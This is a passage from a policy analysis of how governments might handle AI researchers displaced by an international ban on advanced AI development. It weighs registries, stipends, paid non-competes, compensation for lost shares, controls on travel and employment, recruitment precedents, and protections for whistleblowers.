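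One way to reduce this effect is to register employers and make them report on their staff, as both Law No. 25 and the pathogen rules did in part. This takes most of the burden off individuals but misses people without an employer, such as the retired founder of an AI company. Another way is to remove people from the list some years after they leave the field. This would be harder to defend under a successful ban than in a fast-moving field, where an expert's knowledge soon goes out of date. If the field hardly advances, what a core researcher knew when the ban began could still be valuable ten years later.

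## Paying researchers to do other work, and the cost

With a registry, a government could learn that a displaced practitioner had left for a foreign laboratory, but the registry would not give the practitioner a new reason to stay, as a payment might. Scher and colleagues favour incentives in the commentary on their draft agreement but name no sum, so any estimate of the cost has to start from AI researchers' current pay and a guess at how many would need help.

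### What a payment can buy

Under redirection, the ISTC's method, a sponsor pays researchers to do permitted work. This takes up some of their working time and gives them colleagues who would notice a long absence, but it doesn't stop them from doing restricted research in the evenings. The work also keeps their skills in practice, which is a drawback when the sponsor fears those skills.

Paying researchers not to work buys delay. Some companies already do this with paid non-competes, in which someone who resigns keeps receiving a salary for a fixed period and in return does not join a competitor. Meanwhile, their secrets go out of date and their skills fade. But someone with a salary, free time and no colleagues is also well placed to start a private project.

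Compensation covers what people lose through a ban, such as the value of their shares or the rest of a career. It mainly reduces opposition, because people who expect it have less reason to fight the law in court or campaign for its repeal. Once paid, they are as free to take a foreign job as before.

### What AI researchers earn now

OpenAI's London subsidiary spent about £258 million on an average staff of 110 in 2025, including £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the total at $3.1 million per employee, about twice the 2024 average. The London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who probably earn less than the researchers.

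Fortune (2026) reports that stock awards averaged $1.5 million across OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in one quarter of 2026, roughly $1.1 billion of it in shares (TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). The table multiplies that quarter's figures by four to estimate a full year.

| Staff | Year | Shares per head | Total per head |
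|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London | 2025 | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI, all | 2025 | $1.5 million | not reported |
| Anthropic, all | 2026 | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |

Excluding shares, Anthropic spends about $460,000 a year on each employee, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. A $500,000 stipend would therefore roughly replace the cash part of an average employee's package, but not the shares.

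Core researchers can earn far more than the average. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that Meta was offering his staff $100 million bonuses, and said at the time that nobody had accepted. Meta later hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta's offers to senior researchers and executives reached hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion.

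Russian scientists took ISTC grants worth about $4,400 for a year's work because their institutes paid around $100 a month, often late. Nobody leaving a leading AI company would be that poor. Some employees are already rich. In April 2026 Anthropic finished buying back about $4.66 billion of its shares from selected holders, including current and former employees (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 non-founder employees would each hold at least $100 million after the company's stock market listing that November. The estimate comes from a model, and Reuters could not verify it (VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*).

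Someone with $100 million has little need for a foreign government's money and would hardly notice a stipend. A large cluster of chips and the freedom to use it might still tempt them. A payment programme would therefore probably make little difference for the richest core researchers.

A stipend would matter more to the thousands of researchers who are well paid but not rich. A sponsor could offer them less than they earn now, because companies have bid up their pay while racing each other, and a ban would end most of that race. The stipend would still have to compete with ordinary software jobs and with offers from governments outside the ban, which could be very large. If Meta can offer one person $100 million, so can a state that wants superintelligence. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people to lead a frontier training run, and matching a $100 million offer for 150 people would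 cost $15 billion.

### Paid non-competes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to keep some of its British staff from joining a rival for up to a year after they leave, and pays them in the meantime (heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, based on a Business Insider report). The clauses particularly affect people on key projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of models, and the full year applies to some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025).

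These reports are evidence that an AI company thinks a year's delay is worth a senior researcher's salary, but they don't show whether the delay works, since neither gives the number of people affected or how many kept to the terms. Google calls the clauses standard. Critics told reporters that the clauses stifle talent and may push researchers abroad, which is the outcome a ban's sponsors would most want to avoid.

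A year's delay would also be worth less under a ban. Google benefits from the delay because its rivals' methods change while the researcher is not working. If a ban slowed the field, the researcher's knowledge would stay useful for much longer, and the state would have to keep paying. Enforcement would be harder too. Google can easily find out that a former employee has joined OpenAI, but a secret state project would hide who worked for it.

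Paid leave could still be useful at the start. Officials would need months to decide which projects were controlled and which were prohibited, and meanwhile thousands of people would not know whether their work was legal. A year's leave for 150 core researchers, at the average cash salary in OpenAI's London office, would cost about $160 million. The ISTC's sponsors had no such stopgap and took more than two years to open the center.

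### Permitted work and the skills it keeps

Most displaced practitioners would probably move into application-specific AI, which Article VIII permits and encourages, and private employers would pay for much of it. This work would exercise most of the forbidden skills. Someone training a model for drug discovery still has to clean data, diagnose failed runs and divide the calculation among many chips.

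Under the draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, for example from a published list, because a new method would be a sign of restricted research. Researchers would still know how to train models but would get out of the habit of inventing methods. And since no run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody would get fresh practice with larger ones.

Alignment research on existing models would preserve researchers' skills more fully than other redirected work, and might improve them, because the researchers would still be studying how general-purpose models learn. Even so, there is a strong reason to fund it, because it is the only redirected work that could directly shorten the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once the alignment field has built a record of solving its problems over several years. Alignment research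 also needs public money most, since a company barred from training stronger models has less reason to pay for aligning them. But Scher and colleagues call the field nascent and think it has made little progress, so it is doubtful whether it could use thousands of newcomers well within a year or two.

The draft agreement would itself create some jobs. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored data centres, auditors would sit inside former AI laboratories, and engineers would design tamper-resistant monitoring to build into chips. This work could employ many of the core researchers, but probably not tens of thousands of people. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 1,000 data centres would need 2,000 inspectors, or perhaps 6,000 to cover nights and holidays. The draft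 also limits short-notice inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

Inspectors have to recognise a forbidden training run, so they keep much of the knowledge needed to carry one out. They also learn how violators get caught. A government planning to cheat would value a former inspector even more than a former engineer, so inspectors' contracts would need their own limits on later work.

Security research moves people further from training large models. There is plenty to do, since Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably exploit flaws in current monitoring technology, so they want on-site inspection, or the chips switched off, until the technology improves. A researcher who spent five years on security would lose some tacit knowledge of how to train large models. But many researchers would need retraining first, and skill at finding flaws in a monitoring system is also useful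 for evading it.

Researchers' skill in AI would fade most if they moved to another science. Luan recruited physicists and mathematicians to his laboratory, and some of them could return to their old fields. They would be years behind their former colleagues and earn much less, so a programme might have to support them for a long time before anyone else would employ them. The programme would also be funding physics research that no physics funder had chosen.

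The work that is easiest to arrange therefore tends to preserve the most skill. Scher and colleagues face a similar choice over chips. They acknowledge that destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, the period between a group's decision to build superintelligence and its success, but they prefer to keep the chips under monitoring because they have other uses. Keeping a company's whole training team together on medical AI would likewise shorten breakout time, because a government that abandoned the ban could return the team to its old work within weeks. Splitting the team among several employers would slow that return but give inspectors more places to visit.

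### Compensation for lost shares

Compensating staff for their shares could cost more than all the stipends. When Anthropic went public at $83 a share, staff awards covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at that price, or an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*). Subtracting the average of $2.91 a share that option holders must pay would lower the total by only about $5 billion.

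A government that promised to compensate staff fully would have to choose how to measure their loss. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record $26.8 billion of expense for awards already granted, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about a ninth of the market value. The measure would also depend on the date chosen, because the shares' opening price of $111.50 added some $80 billion to the value of the same awards. A ban would not make the shares worthless, because the company could keep selling its existing models, so the true loss would be some unknown fraction of any of these sums.

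Share compensation would also go to the wrong people if the aim were to keep dangerous skills at home. Hill's chief executive told Reuters that a junior employee who joined Anthropic early should do better than a senior one who arrived just before the listing. The company offered shares to administrative assistants and gave its chief financial officer options worth roughly $1 billion, though no foreign AI programme would be trying to hire them. A brilliant researcher hired a month before the ban might hold very little stock.

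Other shareholders would ask for the same treatment, and staff awards were only about a sixth of Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation. A government could argue against paying any of them because the company's prospectus listed 88 risks, beginning with models that behave in unintended or misaligned ways (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). People who bought shares after reading that had reason to expect regulation. Employees who accepted shares in place of salary have a better claim, but it rests on fairness, and paying them would do little for security.

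### The tobacco buyout

The United States compensated a much larger group in 2004, when Congress ended a tobacco quota system dating from 1938. A quota gave its owner the right to sell a certain weight of tobacco. Owners received $7 for each pound of quota and active growers received $3, at a total cost of $9.6 billion over ten years (Capehart 2005, *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*). Manufacturers and importers paid for this through a levy. On cigarettes, the levy came to about five cents a pack (Womach 2005, *Tobacco Quota Buyout*).

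The scheme was practical because the government already had records of every quota in its county offices. The scheme based payments on quotas for 2002, a year already past, so nobody could plant more tobacco to collect more money. An AI programme could copy this by paying only people who had done restricted research before a cutoff date earlier than the ban's announcement.

The buyout also has limits as a model. About 416,000 people owned quotas, but only 57,000 of them were farming tobacco. The rest were landlords, who received an average of about $16,000 over the ten years. Recipients could sell their claims to a bank for a lump sum, after which the government had no payments left to withhold. The buyout also didn't stop anyone from growing tobacco. Congress abolished the limits on who could grow it and how much, and economists expected production to rise. The buyout is good evidence that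 a state can compensate several hundred thousand people for losing a legal privilege, but it isn't evidence of whether payment keeps people out of a banned trade.

Womach describes how the campaign for payments to tobacco farmers gained strength when the farmers were joined by anti-smoking groups and the cigarette company Philip Morris, who wanted the Food and Drug Administration to have power over tobacco products. Congress dropped the FDA power from the bill and kept the payments. Supporters of an AI ban who offered compensation to win over the industry would need the ban and the compensation in the same law.

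### A budget

The yearly cost of a stipend programme is *N* × *q* × *w*, where *N* is the number of people displaced, *q* is the share of them who need support and *w* is the yearly payment per person. In the table, *N* is 5,000 for the technical staff of leading companies, 70,000 for the draft agreement's count of conference attendees and 300,000 for a much wider ban on most AI research. The assumed payments are $500,000 for the companies' staff and $150,000 for everyone else.

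| People | Payment | Yearly cost if all need it | Yearly cost if one in five does | 20 years, all | 20 years, one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 70,000 | $150,000 | $10.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $210 billion | $42 billion |
| 300,000 | $150,000 | $45 billion | $9 billion | $900 billion | $180 billion |

The ISTC funded about $1.2 billion of projects between 1994 and 2017. The smallest 20-year total is eight times that, and the largest is 750 times. Doubling the ISTC's figure to allow for inflation would still leave these multiples at 4 and 375. The difference comes from the amount paid per person. The ISTC paid slightly more people than the 70,000 in the middle row, but they received an average of $7,500 each in total, while 20 years at $150,000 a year comes to $3 million.

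The sums are less striking when compared with what the industry pays. OpenAI awarded about $6 billion in stock for 2025, or $1.5 million for each of 4,000 people. That is more than twice the yearly cost of paying all 5,000 technical staff.

The payment rate is the least certain assumption at the top of the scale. If the 5,000 insisted on the average package in OpenAI's London office, the cost would rise from $2.5 billion to $15.5 billion a year. At the lower end, the length of support matters more. Few people would stay on a stipend for 20 years, since most would retire, change careers or find a better-paid lawful job. If a tenth of those remaining left the programme each year, supporting one in five of the 70,000 for 20 years would cost about $18 billion instead of $42 billion.

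### Transfers and real losses

A stipend moves money from taxpayers to researchers, so the payment itself does not make the country as a whole poorer. The cost to the country is whatever useful work goes undone, plus the cost of running the programme and raising the tax.

Suppose the programme pays 14,000 people, one in five of 70,000, and that each would otherwise do ordinary work worth $150,000 a year. If their redirected work is worth $100,000 each, the lost output is $0.7 billion a year. If administration adds 10% to the $2.1 billion of stipends, and each dollar of tax costs the economy another 25 cents by discouraging work and investment, the total cost to the economy is about $1.5 billion a year. Paying the same people to stay at home would cost about $2.9 billion, because all of their output would be lost.

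The result changes if the researchers would otherwise have been unemployed. Hiring them then displaces no other work, and the $1.4 billion of useful work they do exceeds the $0.8 billion cost of administration and taxes. This favours limiting redirection to people who have looked for lawful work and failed to find it. Drawing people away from good jobs in medicine or engineering would do harm without improving safety.

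Society would bear the cost of the ban itself whether or not anyone paid the researchers. Anthropic's revenue was $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months before its listing, but this is a poor measure of the loss, because part of that revenue pays for computing and the company could keep selling its existing models. Mint reports that the research firm IDC expects AI to add a cumulative $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, a forecast Anthropic thought was probably too low. If a ban cost even 1% of that, the loss would be $225 billion, enough to pay stipends to all 70,000 people for more than 20 years. Supporters of a ban would weigh this loss against the catastrophe they expect to avoid, and the stipends would hardly affect that comparison.

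### People who would have complied anyway

Most of the money would go to people who were never going to break the law. Scher and colleagues expect this, writing that most researchers "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". The useful figure is therefore the cost per violation prevented.

Scher guesses that between 1% and 10% of frontier research would continue illegally under a ban. Suppose the same share of the 5,000 technical staff would take part, and that stipends would halve that number, the most that Ball and Gerber's survey would support. At 10%, the programme would stop 250 people at $10 million each per year. At 1%, it would stop 25 people at $100 million each per year. Someone who believes that a single team could cause human extinction would pay either price. Others would first want to know how many violators the same money could catch through inspections and intelligence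 work.

Officials could try to save money by paying only the researchers most likely to defect, but researchers would soon learn what officials looked for and would have a reason to seek foreign job offers just to get the stipend. OpenAI faced similar pressure when Meta began hiring away its staff. It gave employees one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions, and dropped its rule that they must work six months before receiving any shares. If a government responded to offers in the same way, its spending would depend on what foreign recruiters offered.

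A flat rate based on past work avoids this, but it also pays many people who need no persuading. Whistleblower rewards waste less money, because the state pays only when it receives evidence. Scher and colleagues raise the idea but note that other governments may see it as paying their citizens to betray them.

### Who would pay, and on what terms

The obvious counterpart to the tobacco levy is a levy on AI companies. Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $2.5 billion would be about 6% of its annual revenue at that rate. Cigarette makers could pay their levy because people kept buying cigarettes, but AI companies could pay only while their existing models still sold well. Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. If the ban ruined some of these companies, the levy would fail just as their staff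 needed it, so governments would have to guarantee the payments.

Each government could pay its own researchers, and the United States would then bear most of the cost. This would leave out people in countries that had no say in the ban. The ISTC's Western sponsors paid scientists whose own states could not afford to, but those states had agreed to the payments, and Russian officials approved every proposal first. American stipends for researchers in China would look like recruitment, as would Chinese stipends for Americans. An international fund would be easier to accept if it paid people where they already lived.

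An AI programme could correct some known faults of earlier programmes. The ISTC paid its average participant for about a third of the year and had no right to ask about the rest. An AI programme could offer full-time posts and require a short statement of other work before each year's payment. It could also ask former participants where they were working for several years after the money stopped, and keep paying a small amount to those who answered. Payments would have to be non-transferable, so that nobody could sell them to a bank as the quota owners did.

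If there were more qualified applicants than places, officials could choose among them by lottery, which would give the sponsors the fair comparison group that the ISTC never had.

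## Controls on researchers' movement

A stipend leaves a researcher free to accept a better offer from abroad, while a movement control makes it illegal to accept some offers, however much they pay. Exit limits stop people from leaving the country, and entry limits keep foreigners out. Limits on foreign employment prohibit work for certain foreign employers, wherever the person does it. Limits on sharing prohibit passing controlled knowledge to foreigners already in the country.

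### Why borders are not enough

A government outside an AI ban might want help from an engineer in San Francisco who knows how to keep very large training runs from failing. An exit limit can stop her from flying there, but the government could still send one of its own engineers to California to learn from her. An entry limit lets the United States refuse that visitor a visa. If the foreign engineer already works alongside her, neither border rule applies, and only a limit on sharing would make it illegal for her to pass on what she knows.

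A researcher could also stay at home and join a foreign team by video call, reading its code, looking at the graphs from a failing run and telling the team which setting to change. She never crosses a border and nobody visits her, so the limit on foreign employment is the only one of the four controls that clearly applies. AI work is well suited to remote help because the people who run large clusters usually connect to them over a network.

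American export policy had the same gap for chips. Washington bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries and use them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users.

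The rule concerns computing power and puts no duty on individual engineers, but a ban could use the same method for people. The draft by Scher and colleagues would gather large clusters into monitored facilities, which could record who logs in and from where. Those records would reveal an engineer who worked remotely on a declared cluster, but not one who advised a team with a hidden cluster, the case that would worry a ban's sponsors most.

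### Existing controls and their terms

The table sets out five controls that governments have applied to people with sensitive knowledge.

| Control | Whom it binds | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet exit visas | Anyone the state believed knew secrets | Leaving the country | No fixed limit |
| Russian exit law of 1996 | People who had access to the two highest grades of state secret and agreed to the limit in their employment contract | Leaving the country | Up to 5 years after last access, extendable to 10 in total |
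| US deemed export rule | Anyone in the United States who holds controlled technology | Releasing it to a foreign national without a licence | As long as the technology is controlled |
| US chip rule of October 2022 | American citizens, permanent residents and companies, anywhere in the world | Supporting advanced chip making in China without a licence | No end date |
| US law of 2022 on former intelligence staff | People who held certain intelligence posts | Security-related work for foreign governments and companies they control | At least 30 months after leaving |

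The Soviet authorities could refuse an exit visa on secrecy grounds long after the applicant had last had access to secret information. They removed the physicist Andrei Sakharov from weapons work in 1968, yet in 1975 they refused to let him collect his Nobel Peace Prize because of what he knew. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to emigrate in 1970 and received permission in 1987. Applicants often lost their jobs as soon as they applied, so the policy also produced unemployed experts with a grievance against the state.

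The 1996 law was a large improvement because it set a time limit, required prior consent and allowed appeals. The European Court of Human Rights still found that Russia applied it too broadly. Bartik v. Russia (2006) concerned a former employee of a state rocket company whom officials had refused a passport for foreign travel for several years after he resigned. The court ruled against Russia, partly because he could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country. Judges could raise the same objection to exit limits on AI researchers, who could send secrets by email.

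Exit limits work against people who have to travel. In 1992, for example, Russian officers stopped missile specialists bound for North Korea. But a limit with a fixed term eventually lets scientists leave. Under a five-year limit, a scientist who last saw secret papers in 1990 could have left in 1995, about a year before a foreign weapons expert allegedly began helping Iran.

The US deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. It covers conversations as well as documents, and it applies to a company's own foreign staff. The rule exempts releases to US permanent residents and people with US asylum, along with published information and research that scientists intend to publish. In its present form, it would cover little of the work that an AI ban restricts, because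 so much of the field's knowledge is public.

The MIRI draft would go further and stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. American courts have not settled whether the government may do this. The annotations on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cite a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

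The October 2022 US rule applies to Americans wherever they are, so it covers remote work as well as a job in Shanghai. They need a licence, which officials refuse by default, to help Chinese factories make chips above certain technical levels. Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The rule is weak because it depends on nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when it took effect and has since become a Chinese citizen again. The rule never covered a Dutch engineer with the same skills, although other Dutch or American rules might apply to the equipment.

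Congress passed the limit on former intelligence staff in 2022, after three Americans with intelligence or military backgrounds did hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The three agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Violating the limit can lead to up to five years in prison, but officials can grant waivers.

Of the five controls, the intelligence law is the most useful model for core researchers, because it applies wherever they go, and to remote work. It covers only work for foreign governments and the companies they control, but private companies make most of the leading AI models, so an AI version would have to ban kinds of work instead of kinds of employer. Enforcement would still depend on reporting duties or on investigators noticing foreign payments.

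### China's rules for its AI staff

China has published some of its controls, while others are known only from journalists' unnamed sources. The main published rule is a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and its stated aims include protecting national security and travellers' rights, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

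Article 4 of China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (translated in Sinocism, 2026) lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans for certain other offences to between six months and three years but sets no maximum for technology cases. The authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, which may be the case in many disputes over AI.

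Lawyers and export-control specialists disagree about how far the regulation reaches. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read it as requiring a violation, so the authorities may not stop someone from leaving just because of their occupation or employer. They warn that oral communication, cloud storage and remote access could each count as a transfer of controlled technology. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises on export controls, takes a broader view in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It considers that the regulation gives clear legal grounds for an exit ban wherever national security may be at risk, even if no particular export law has been breached.

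On technology, the translated text supports Song and Guan, because it makes a violation a condition of the travel curbs. That condition may offer little protection in practice. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the internet regulator has said that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

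Two other measures affect how often officials could impose exit bans. Rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). In October, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, some of them in AI, whose export China would ban or restrict (Associated Press, *China Moves to Curb Tech Exports, Including AI, Citing National Security Risks*, 2026). A longer list means that more conversations could break the rules and so justify an exit ban.

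Press accounts go back to early 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from local officials and noted that there was no official travel ban.

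By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement. Some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Officials reportedly chose them for their importance to national technology priorities, not by job title alone (Business Today, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

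Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that by September the requirement had spread to some spouses and children, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it applied to every listed person's family, and said that Beijing planned to add names over time. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment. The accounts are plausible because China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. But nobody outside the government knows how many AI staff are on the list or how often officials refuse a trip.

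The published exit ban in Article 4 applies to people because of something they have done, whereas the reported approval system applies to them because of what they know. If Song and Guan are right, the new regulation does not authorise such a system by itself, so the system must rest on other rules or on informal pressure.

The most public case involves Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots that Meta agreed to buy for $2 billion. Chinese authorities reportedly barred its chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026, and Beijing blocked the deal the next month. That was six months before the regulation took effect. The regulation may therefore have given an existing practice a firmer legal basis, as CISTEC suggests.

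China imposes these limits to protect its technology and catch up with the United States in AI, so they are weak evidence for how a ban would work. They do show that a state can impose travel approval on employees of private companies within a year or two. They may also backfire. Bloomberg notes that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying for good and leaving earlier in their careers. A government that announced exit limits before an AI ban began would give its core researchers the same reason to leave early.

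### Recruiting researchers instead

Governments can also keep expertise away from rivals by bringing the experts to their own country. The United States began recruiting German weapons specialists in July 1945 as Operation Overcast, later renamed Paperclip. It first offered short contracts, while the specialists' families stayed in Germany. In September 1946 President Truman approved a larger programme that excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi. Officials rewrote some specialists' files to get around this condition. By 1959 the operation had brought roughly 1,600 specialists to the United States.

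Paperclip aimed both to use German knowledge and to deny it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union took German specialists by force, moving more than 2,000 from its zone of Germany within days in October 1946. American terms were milder, but Wernher von Braun's rocket team at Fort Bliss in Texas had entered the country without visas and at first could not leave the base without an escort. Pay was therefore only part of the control that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Von Braun's team also went on building missiles, now for the United States, whereas a ban would have to stop people from using their dangerous skills at all.

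The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made recruitment voluntary. Immigrants in the relevant visa category normally needed a job offer from an American employer, who usually had to show that no qualified American worker was available. The act waived the job offer for the scientists it covered and classed them as having exceptional ability, whether or not they held advanced degrees. The scheme lapsed in 1996. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (Pronskikh, 2026) reports that Congress revived it in 2002, raising the ceiling from 750 visas to 950, and that it expired for good in 2006.

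Vitaly Pronskikh, of the University of North Carolina, thinks the act mattered more as a signal of welcome than for the visas it offered, because applicants found the evidence requirements onerous. He cites estimates that about 15,000 researchers left the former Soviet Union from the 1990s to the 2010s, and that about 10,000 scientists and engineers entered the United States in the 1990s alone. The original 750 visas would have covered less than 8% of those arrivals even if each had gone to a different scientist, which supports his view.

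Most of the emigration was ordinary and did not help a hostile weapons programme. About 70% of those who left in the early years found posts in universities or research organisations. The emigrants included 2,000 to 3,000 particle and nuclear physicists, or 5–7% of the world's workforce in those fields. A space reactor programme brought up to 50 Russian specialists to the United States when the American government bought Soviet TOPAZ-II reactors for about $13 million. Ordinary employers and technology purchases evidently attracted far more experts than the special visas could.

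Pronskikh's main subject is why scientists who arrived after about 2000 had less successful careers than those who came in the early 1990s. The usual explanation is that the best left first. He blames conditions in the United States instead:

- The first arrivals brought methods that American laboratories lacked, but these lost their rarity once other scientists had published and absorbed them.
- The special visa route closed.
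- Later arrivals competed with many more Chinese and Indian scientists trained in the United States. In 2005 American universities awarded 3,827 doctorates to Chinese citizens and 255 to Russians.
- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, security checks became stricter and colleagues more wary of foreigners.

He adds that many later arrivals joined groups of fellow Russian speakers, which gave them jobs but few chances to become independent.

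Pronskikh's evidence is stronger for the scale of the migration than for this explanation. He acknowledges that no registry links the emigrants to their careers, so he combines totals, surveys and individual cases. He claims that early and late arrivals were of similar ability but does not measure it. He describes the Russian-speaking groups from his own observation at a single laboratory, and he infers from indirect evidence that Soviet methods were no longer rare. He also concedes that some later arrivals may have preferred industry. Like Ganguli's data, the publication records behind the emigration estimates would miss anyone who left to do secret weapons work.

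If Pronskikh is right about demand, an AI ban would remove what made recruitment work, because American laboratories hired Soviet physicists to use their knowledge. Under a ban, no lawful employer could hire someone to improve frontier training, so a visa that doesn't require a job offer would be more necessary than in 1992 but would lead to less attractive work. Entry limits can also push away the people whom recruitment is supposed to attract. After 2001, an American clearance called Visas Mantis applied to foreign scholars in about 200 technical fields, whatever their nationality, and waits could run to months.

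Recruitment would also be harder to reconcile with a treaty. The MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to approve the main decisions. If either began hiring the other's core researchers, the other could reasonably suspect it of assembling a team to break out of the ban. Recruitment makes more sense for researchers in countries outside the agreement.

### The right to leave a country

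Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A state may restrict this right only by law, only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and only in ways consistent with the rest of the covenant. The treaty gives foreigners no general right to enter a country, so limits on entry raise far fewer legal problems than limits on exit.

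The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant concluded in its General Comment No. 27 (1999) that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because the person holds state secrets. Restrictions must also be proportionate and use the least intrusive means that would work. Courts give these interpretations weight, but no one can enforce them directly. The Soviet Union ratified the covenant in 1973 and continued to refuse exit visas. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the covenant does not bind China as a party.

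A limit on leaving the country that covered every displaced practitioner would almost certainly fail the committee's test, because most of them could not build a frontier model alone and any of them could work remotely for a project abroad. A limit on the few hundred most capable people has a better chance, especially if it lasts for a fixed time and a court can review each case. Even then, the government would need to explain why it was not enough to ban people from working for prohibited projects abroad, which would leave them free to visit their families.

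Supporters of a ban would answer that human extinction is a graver danger than the leak of any state secret. The covenant allows states to suspend the right to leave in a proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and someone who accepts MIRI's account of the risk could argue that AI meets this condition. But emergency powers are meant to be temporary, and the ban may have to last for decades. A sceptical court would also ask whether keeping researchers in the country is strictly required when states could monitor the chips instead.

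Consent is another difficulty. The Russian law of 1996 applies to people who accepted the exit limit in their contracts before they saw the secrets. AI researchers never agreed to such a limit, and one based on past work would penalise them for work that was lawful when they did it. A government could avoid this by putting the limit only in contracts for new sensitive posts, such as inspectors or staff in monitored laboratories. That would be fairer, but it would not cover the experienced people who left the field when the ban began.

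### Whistleblowers who need to leave

Limits on researchers leaving a country could conflict with the earlier MIRI treaty draft. Its Article X forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, including "restriction of movement" and "visa cancellation", according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. States must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct papers and arrange secure transit. The protection extends to family members and close associates who help the whistleblower or face danger because of the disclosure.

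Suppose a researcher in a secret state project has evidence of an illegal training run. If every trip needs the state's approval, she has to ask the government she wants to accuse for permission to leave. She could claim protection only by revealing herself, and a refusal on security grounds would look routine. A rule like the one reported in China would also restrict her spouse and children, so she might escape on a conference trip but have to leave them behind. States could evade the treaty's ban on retaliation by restricting everyone on the list before anyone has spoken out.

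Asylum could also defeat the purpose of an exit limit, because whistleblowers from a secret project would probably know restricted methods and would take that knowledge to another country. A government that wanted core researchers could encourage them to make weak accusations and then accept them as refugees. The draft protects only people who act in good faith and provide credible information, but officials would have to judge this before the journey, and neither the accused state nor the state that wants the researcher would be neutral.

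The treaty body could make the first decision on a whistleblower's safe conduct. Its inspectors could take a confidential statement at an embassy or during a routine interview, then issue safe-conduct papers under a rule that no state may hold back anyone who carries them. The host country would have to apply the same employment limits to the whistleblower as to its own researchers. The arrangement would still leave out anyone who could not reach an inspector, which is a strong reason to prefer employment limits over exit limits for most researchers.

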